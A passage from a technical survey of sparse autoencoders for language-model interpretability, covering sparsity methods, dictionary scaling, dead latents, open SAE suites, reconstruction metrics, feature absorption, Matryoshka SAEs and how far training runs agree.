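The average input contained 11.5 features, but TopK did well even with k far above that, as long as some inputs contained at least k features. It failed at k = 30, where every input contained fewer than k features and TopK had to activate latents with no matching feature. This failure was much sharper than the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw when L0 was too high, so their advice to start with a high L0 has limits.

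The last row shows that the choice of target frequencies still matters in the method Chen and colleagues describe as nearly tuning-free. Every feature in this test occurred in about 9% of inputs, and the narrower set of targets didn't include that frequency. Still, a wide range of frequencies is easier to guess than a single k. Because all the features were equally common, the test doesn't show whether the method finds rare ones, which would be the main reason to use several groups.

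On Qwen2.5-1.5B, group bias adaptation with its default targets matched the reconstruction of TopK SAEs at the same L0. Chen and colleagues also compared the latents from separate training runs. The latents agreed more closely across runs with group bias adaptation than with TopK, but L1 produced closer agreement than group bias adaptation in three of four comparisons.

Better control of sparsity may not be enough to recover the true features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Cui, Zhang, Wang and Wang analyse an idealised SAE and find that it generally shrinks or loses these features unless they are extremely sparse. They propose weighting parts of the reconstruction error differently.

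### When long activations win the competition

TopK and BatchTopK select latents by the size of their values, which depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Multiplying the simple input in the earlier example by four changes its values to 12, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. BatchTopK then keeps two latents for the simple input and one fewer than before for the complex input, although the mix of features in the simple input has not changed.

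Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a mistake for most current transformers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block uses it. In their tests, swapping the directions of activations between random tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. They therefore score latent i with

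eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + bᵢ

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder offset, wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, and training chooses a and b. With a = 1, this is the ordinary dot product up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 the length has no effect. Training settled on an a of about 0.26 when all latents shared one value and an average of 0.08 when each had its own.

Naihin and Stambler tested the change on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents. Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. When text was classified using only the single most informative latent, average accuracy was 81.3% with the new score (each latent having its own a) and 66.7% with the ordinary one. The new score gave higher accuracy on seven of the eight datasets and lower accuracy only on sentiment, where the length of an activation may carry useful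 information. It also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points with ordinary TopK, but they have not tested it with JumpReLU or gated SAEs.

The ordinary SAE may have been an unusually weak baseline. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. An SAE from another source had the same fault, so the problem was not unique to one training run. The new score also did not make latents easier to describe. In an automated test, about a fifth of the latents counted as interpretable with either score.

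### What a comparison at equal L0 can establish

Most of the reported gains come from comparing reconstruction at the same L0. This fairly tests which method preserves the most information with a given number of coefficients, which matters for replacing a model's activations with reconstructions while keeping the model working. It also exposes real faults such as shrinkage. But when the baseline is an L1 SAE, as Barez and colleagues note, a better score may reflect the absence of shrinkage rather than a better dictionary.

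At equal L0, the dictionary that reconstructs activations better is not necessarily the more correct one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the trained dictionary reconstructed better than the true one at every L0 below 11, so choosing by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the true dictionary. In an extreme case given by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with k = 1 and an unlimited number of latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each its own atom, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

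Two SAEs with equal reconstruction can also differ greatly, as Naihin and Stambler's did. Barez and colleagues cite results from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, in which better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably improve performance on other tasks. They add that two runs of the same method can learn substantially different latents, and that few published comparisons check whether the gap between methods is larger than the gap between runs.

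## Dictionary size, training compute and the error that remains

In 2024, two companies trained dictionaries with millions of latents on their own commercial models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had 34 million latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

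### Why the dictionaries are so large

A large model learns about many things that rarely come up in text, and a small dictionary has too few latents to represent them. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It looked for latents specific to each concept and estimated how often the concept's name appears in the SAE's training text. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, but larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by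 the number of latents still active after training. The largest dictionary had about 12 million active latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

By this rule, a latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion active latents. Each latent has an encoder row and an atom, so the number of weights is twice the number of latents times the length of an activation. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, but at an illustrative width of 4,096 the totals are:

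| Latents | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion |
| 4,194,304 | 34 billion |
| 33,554,432 | 275 billion |
| 1 billion | 8.2 trillion |

These totals are for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues think they have probably fallen orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They write that finding them all in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

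The rule linking a concept's frequency to whether it has a latent is only approximate. "Scaling Monosemanticity" counted names by searching for them as separate words, which gives false matches for an element like lead, whose name has other meanings. The SAE's training text also resembled Sonnet's, so the result doesn't show which text a concept must be common in. If the SAE's text is what matters, researchers could get latents for a rare topic just by adding text about it. A concept without its own latent may also still be present in the reconstruction. The paper notes that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

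### Dividing compute between latents and training

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, training more latents therefore means taking fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations at small scale and recorded which one gave the lowest training loss for each amount of compute.

The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor always reduced the loss by about the same proportion. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. With 100 times as much compute, it was therefore best to use somewhat more than 10 times as many latents and somewhat fewer than 10 times as many steps. The team used these fitted power laws to choose the number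 of steps for the dictionary with 34 million latents.

All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The training loss is only a proxy for what researchers want from a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to be easier to interpret, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best quantity to minimise. Gao and colleagues add that a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily even if its latents, which are what people use an SAE for, are no better. Training for the lowest loss a compute budget allows therefore makes less sense for an SAE than for a language model, which people use for its predictions.

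Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, 16 times as many latents require about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute. They note that this trend must break at some point, because the number of tokens that train each latent would otherwise shrink towards zero. If training must include each feature some fixed number of times, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Something mentioned once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used for its largest SAE.

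### What the GPT-4 fits predict

Gao and colleagues took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and used TopK SAEs with k active latents per token. For SAEs trained until the error stopped falling, they fitted the error with

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. Only the first term depends on n. The second is a floor that no number of latents can lower, although it falls slowly as k rises. The formula gives these errors:

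| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the team did not have enough compute to train the SAE with 16 million latents until its error stopped falling. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128, so a larger dictionary helps more when more latents can be active at once.

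Including a floor on the error made the fits much better, though Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be one. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features. In the extreme case this would be unstructured noise, which a sparse code can hardly compress. They also trained SAEs on smaller models built like GPT-4. With k held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly.

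### Why latents die

Many of the latents in the Sonnet dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

Increasing the dictionary from 4 million to 34 million latents multiplied the compute per training step by eight but the number of active latents by only about four.

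Latents die because gradient descent cannot improve a latent that is never active. When a latent's coefficient is zero, a small change to its atom does not affect the reconstruction, and neither does a small change to its encoder row, because the ReLU or TopK step still returns zero. Early in training, a large update or the L1 penalty can easily leave a latent inactive on every input. The reconstruction loss then provides no gradient to the latent's own weights, so the latent recovers only if changes elsewhere in the SAE make it active again.

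One remedy for dead latents is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used on their one-layer model. At a few points during training, they looked for inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly and pointed each dead latent's atom and encoder row at one of them, so that the latent restarted where there was error to remove. They made the new encoder rows short so that the restarted latents had little effect at first. Classical methods replaced unused atoms in a similar way.

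Tied initialisation is meant to prevent latents from dying. Each encoder row starts parallel to its atom, and training can then move the two apart. This probably helps because a latent with unrelated starting directions responds to one direction in the input and adds a different one to the reconstruction. That usually increases the error, so training reduces the latent's activity until it no longer activates. If the directions match, the latent is active when its atom is useful.

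Gao and colleagues combined tied initialisation with an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents directly. After the usual reconstruction x̂, some error e = x − x̂ remains. The SAE takes the dead latents with the highest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to compute a reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The second loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones leave out, until some of their values are among the k largest. It adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses values the encoder has already computed.

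Without measures to prevent it, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests. With tied initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead. Resampling also worked well on the smaller ReLU SAEs they trained for comparison, which had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs.

The usual test for dead latents is somewhat crude. A latent that responds to something found once in 100 million tokens would stay inactive on a sample of 10 million about 90% of the time, so some "dead" latents may just respond to something rare. Active latents can also be flawed. Gao and colleagues write that many randomly sampled activations of their GPT-4 latents did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

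### Storing activations and splitting up the dictionary

Activations from the same passage tend to resemble one another, so a batch taken from one passage would represent the full dataset poorly. Researchers usually run the language model on a large amount of text, save the activations and shuffle them before training. Storing 40 billion activations, each with 4,096 two-byte entries, takes about 330 terabytes for just one place in the model. But once the activations are saved, researchers can train SAEs of several sizes on the same data without running the model again.

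The dictionary is also too large for one chip. At four bytes each, 275 billion weights take up 1.1 terabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two more numbers per weight, which brings the total to 3.3 terabytes. Sharding solves this by giving each chip the encoder rows and atoms for a share of the latents. Every chip receives the same activations and computes values for its latents. The chips then exchange their highest values to find the k largest overall, and add up their parts of the reconstruction.

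Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts of 32,768 latents each. They also used batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with the 2,048 or 4,096 typically used in earlier work, because large batches keep communication between chips low relative to computation.

Sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the zeros in a code, avoid most of the arithmetic in training. An ordinary training step has six large matrix multiplications. Two compute the code and the reconstruction, and four compute gradients for the decoder, the coefficients, the encoder and the offset. Only the multiplication that computes the code has to involve every latent. If 32 latents out of 16 million are active, the reconstruction uses only 32 atoms, and the gradients use only the matching rows and columns. When the other five multiplications require almost no arithmetic, training compute can fall to as little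 as one sixth.

Most of the remaining compute goes to the encoder pass, which still needs more as the dictionary grows. The OpenAI and Anthropic teams both suggest trying a mixture of experts, in which a small network sends each activation to one of several smaller SAEs, so that most latents need no computation.

### Open suites from 2024 to 2026

Most researchers cannot train SAEs at this scale, so several groups have released trained SAEs for open models. Google's Gemma Scope and a separate project, Llama Scope, appeared in 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 3 models. Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026, described in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

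| Suite | Models | Where the SAEs are | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and its parts | 32,000 or 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Every layer and its parts | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights | Every layer, in three places | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion weights | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
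| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and part of 8B | Three places per layer in the two smaller models | 16,000 or 65,000 for the 1.7B model |

None of these dictionaries comes close to 16 or 34 million latents. The groups used their compute to cover many layers instead, which suits researchers who want to follow a computation through a model. Qwen-Scope provides 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries with a million latents only for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

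Training large SAE suites still takes a lot of compute and storage. Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations (Google DeepMind, 2024). Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of stored data and has more than a trillion SAE weights in total (Google DeepMind, 2025). He and colleagues trained their suite with fewer resources, using 14 graphics processors.

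The training methods have partly converged. The Qwen Team uses TopK with the auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, at the same weight of 1/32, and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its SAEs. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU with tied initialisation and a penalty on latents that activate too often.

Larger dictionaries in these suites are usually better, but not always. On the smaller Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues found that adding latents improved reconstruction and had little effect on the latents' interpretability. But when He and colleagues replaced attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B with reconstructions, the model's performance varied more from layer to layer when the dictionary had 65,000 latents than when it had 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionary split broad latents into narrower, less consistent ones.

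### Measuring what a reconstruction leaves out

Researchers use two main measures of how much a reconstruction keeps. Variance explained compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and compare its prediction loss with the loss when they replace the activation with zeros:

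loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

This score can be very high even when the reconstruction does a lot of damage, because the baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which ruins the model. The GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of the loss. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 10, that score would mean a loss of 2.14. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training compute, so Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. With the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicts text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

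Variance explained can be misleading too, because a few tokens may account for most of the variance. Many transformers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score regardless of how it does on the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

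unexplained share of the rest ≈ (unexplained share overall) / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan also rescored the open suites without the dominant direction. The unexplained share hardly changed for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but it roughly doubled for Gemma Scope 2 and rose by a factor of nearly 100 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen Team had removed activations of extreme length before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed such activations from the test as well, the Qwen-Scope scores with and without the dominant direction nearly agreed.

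In three of the models Delisle and Tan examined, the dominant direction also used up about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard TopK SAE whenever a token had a massive activation. They propose subtracting the direction before the SAE encodes an activation and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models.

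### Error that more latents do not remove

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the reconstruction error of SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x, and tested it on held-out activations.

If an SAE simply lacks some features, such a map should work fairly well. A missing feature with direction d and amount c leaves cd in the error, and a dot product with x gives a reasonable estimate of c. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. It worked less well for larger dictionaries, as expected if they lack fewer features. The researchers checked that the map was not mainly undoing shrinkage.

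The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, the unexplained share of the variance closely followed

0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction left a share of about 0.122, and this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. Engels and colleagues call it nonlinear error. The two fits together give:

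| Latents | Unexplained | Linearly predictable | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Making the dictionary 64 times as large removes less than a third of the error. The last row assumes that the trends continue far beyond a million latents, which nobody has tested on this model. If they do, adding more latents would not remove most of the error that remains at a million.

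The nonlinear part of the error does seem to be different in kind. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and its latents were harder to interpret. Leaving out the nonlinear part still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it is not harmless noise.

A weak encoder explains little of the nonlinear error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Keeping the dictionary but computing the codes with a search for each input reduced this error only very slightly. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

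### When curved families of features use up latents

The returns from a larger dictionary may also be low because some features are not single directions. An earlier section gave the example of a model that represents the day of the week as an angle on a circle. A circle has no natural number of atoms. Suppose an SAE can use one latent per input, and its atoms are evenly spaced around the circle. The average share of the squared length that it misses is then:

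| Latents on the circle | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about three quarters of the remaining error, so adding another latent always helps. But a single latent completely covers a feature with only one direction, so a second adds nothing.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, a simple feature manifold (a curve or surface along which a feature varies). The SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. SAEs trained on a language model could similarly use new latents to divide common manifolds more finely instead of representing rare features.

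Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the error on a manifold with n latents falls as n^(−α), and the i-th most common manifold appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+β)). The total error is lowest when the i-th manifold gets a number of latents proportional to

i^(−(1+β)/(1+α))

If α is larger than β, the latents spread out, and the number of manifolds covered grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If α is smaller than β, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number covered grows only as N^((1+α)/(1+β)).

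For the circle above, α is about 2. It falls to roughly 0.5 for four-dimensional manifolds, because filling a space with more dimensions takes more atoms. If every feature had an α of 0.5 and β were 1, a dictionary 16 times as large would cover only 8 times as many features, and more than a quarter of its latents would go to the most common feature.

Nobody knows these rates for a real model, but the Sonnet dictionaries provide some evidence. The frequency a concept needed to get its own latent was roughly inversely proportional to the number of active latents. If the concepts' names follow the usual pattern for words, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, then the number of concepts covered grew roughly in proportion to the number of active latents. Most of the new latents therefore don't seem to have gone to common manifolds, at least up to 12 million active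 latents. However, the concepts tested all had one-word names, and such concepts may be unusually well suited to single latents. Templeton and colleagues also found that one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven in the largest, so some of the new latents divided existing concepts more finely.

Manifolds might also account for part of the floor in the fitted scaling laws. Enough latents would cover any manifold, but if the error falls very slowly as latents are added, it can be hard to distinguish from a constant over the range of dictionary sizes that researchers have tried. Part of the apparent floor could then shrink, but only with dictionaries far larger than any trained so far.

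## Whether learned latents are the model's own units

Many researchers hope that SAE latents are the units a language model itself computes with. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. In other words, there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members is made of smaller ones. An SAE should find such a set if four premises hold:

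1. An activation is a sum of features that each have a single direction.
2. Few features are present at once.
3. The training objective is lowest at the dictionary of true features.
4. Training reaches that minimum.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the language model, and premises 3 and 4 are about the SAE. The classical uniqueness theorems make premise 3 plausible for data that meet strict conditions, but language systematically violates those conditions because some features never occur without certain others.

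### When the penalty favours the wrong dictionary

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, c appears only with p, although p often appears alone. On the token "short", the activation is p + c. A dictionary with the atoms p and c needs both, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 2. A dictionary with the atoms p and (p + c)/√2 needs only the merged atom, with a coefficient of √2, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty even though it lacks the model's direction c.

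An ordinary encoder can produce the wrong codes exactly. An encoder row equal to p − c gives 1 on p and 0 on p + c. A row equal to √2c gives 0 on p and √2 on p + c. The first latent then looks like a "starts with S" detector on every word except "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and produced it in a small experiment. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one feature occur only alongside a more common one. The common feature's latent was inactive whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's atom pointed along the sum of the two features. The common feature was present in 25% of inputs and the rarer one in 5%, so absorption reduced the pair's average L1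 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27.

Feature splitting is a milder problem. Bricken and colleagues' single base64 latent split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and can be combined. A latent that arbitrarily fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover is worse, because the examples that do activate it all look right.

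Sparsity can also favour merging independent features. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent each colour and shape separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. A larger dictionary has more room for such combinations.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, by testing how it represents the first letters of words, since the correct answer is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to be usually right when active but miss many words, while those in less sparse SAEs caught more words but had more false positives.

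One latent in layer 3 appeared to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. This second latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing it weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it no longer had a significant effect after the team subtracted the "starts with S" component from its contribution, so the model was using the information that the latent had absorbed.

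To measure how often this happens, the team took words that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, and in Gemma it was more common in SAEs with more latents and greater sparsity. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed feature. The method also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to another token.

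Spelling is a convenient test because the hierarchy is perfect. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. An equally clean test is harder to build for deception, where an inactive latent could matter much more.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, and each one consists of the first latents of the next larger one. Its reconstruction loss is

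Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone. The smaller dictionaries have to manage without the more specific latents, so they tend to learn general features.

In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the first latent is inactive on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of ‖p + c‖² = 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it now adds error in the small one.

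Nesting itself introduces a weaker incentive to mix features. With the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the best single atom for the smallest dictionary lies about 13 degrees from p, leaning towards c. The larger dictionaries counteract this, because a tilted atom reconstructs p badly when p appears alone. In Bussmann and colleagues' test on an artificial hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed clear absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE kept general latents active alongside specific ones and its atoms overlapped only slightly with the wrong features.

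On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones, and their atoms were less similar to one another. They were also better for classifying known concepts and for erasing a chosen concept. Their performance on these measures often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other SAEs got worse. But they had slightly worse reconstruction and took modestly longer to train.

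Using a Matryoshka SAE does not ensure that separate training runs learn the same latents. In one comparison on GPT-2 Small with about 32 active latents, Choi and colleagues scored the agreement between runs on a scale where identical dictionaries get 1. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.69, TopK SAEs 0.79 and ReLU SAEs 0.86. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents at different sparsity levels.

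### What different training runs find

If training always reached the true dictionary, SAEs that started from different random weights would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but their initial random weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' total similarity, once by comparing encoder rows and once by comparing atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

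By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more closely than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU SAEs.

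Such disagreement between runs could be harmless if the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, because each run might then find a different selection of true features. Paulo and Belrose found unshared latents with clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. On average, though, the latents found in more runs were easier to interpret.

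Their results from nine runs rule out the simplest version of this explanation. Suppose every run drew its latents at random from one pool of equally likely features, and any two runs shared 42%. A latent from one run would then be missing from all eight others with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. In fact, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Either the pool includes a great many features that training rarely finds, or many of these latents are accidental mixtures. The similarity scores alone can't show which is true.

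Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how training can get stuck at a wrong dictionary even in two dimensions. In their example, each input contains only one of two features, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one of its two latents per input. Suppose the first latent responds to both features with a coefficient of 1 and always reconstructs (1/2, 1/2), while the second latent is dead. The squared errors for the two features add up to 1, and the correct dictionary would have no error, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum.

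In this example, the loss doesn't favour a latent with a single meaning either. While the second latent is dead, the first can point in any direction between the two features and still achieve the lowest possible error of 1. Resampling the dead latent can help the SAE escape this minimum.

Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. Their analysis assumes features are so rare that two almost never occur together. The loss is then zero whenever the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature on its own. Many wrong dictionaries can do this by combining several latents to reconstruct one feature. If only one latent could be active per input, zero loss would require an atom along each feature's direction. The ambiguity therefore depends on how many latents can be active per input, as well as on the data.

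Feature anchoring, the proposed remedy, ties some learned directions to known ones. It substantially improved recovery on artificial data and real activations, but researchers can use it only if they already know some directions.

### Tests where the true features are known

With artificial data, researchers can test premises 3 and 4 while premises 1 and 2 hold by construction. Many earlier tests had fewer than ten features, all independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is larger and more realistic, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the features belong to 128 trees, in which a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does.

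Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million examples each, with an L0 between 15 and 45 and five random starts per setting. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, one for every four features, because dictionaries for language models are presumably also smaller than the number of features. No type recovered the features perfectly. Some errors were unavoidable with so few latents, but curved or dense features cannot explain the failures, because every activation was a sparse sum of single directions.

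Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly, but their atoms were closest to the true features and their latents detected those features best. This fits the results on Gemma, though the comparison somewhat favours Matryoshka SAEs because the data contain the kind of hierarchy they were designed for. SAEs that encode with matching pursuit reconstructed well without learning the true features, apparently by using extra search steps to fit the interference between overlapping directions. A more powerful encoder can therefore make reconstruction an even less reliable guide to whether the dictionary is right.

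### Whether larger dictionaries converge

Faults in the objective and in training might shrink as SAEs grow. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while those that worsened it duplicated information it already had and needed to replace the corresponding latents instead.

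Latents from a larger SAE that had no close match in a smaller one tended to improve the smaller one when added to it, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In a comparison of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary. The meta-SAE represented each atom as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The atom for Albert Einstein was a mixture of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's directions, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 2,304 directions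 also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. The team concludes that no dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and that people should choose a size to suit their task.

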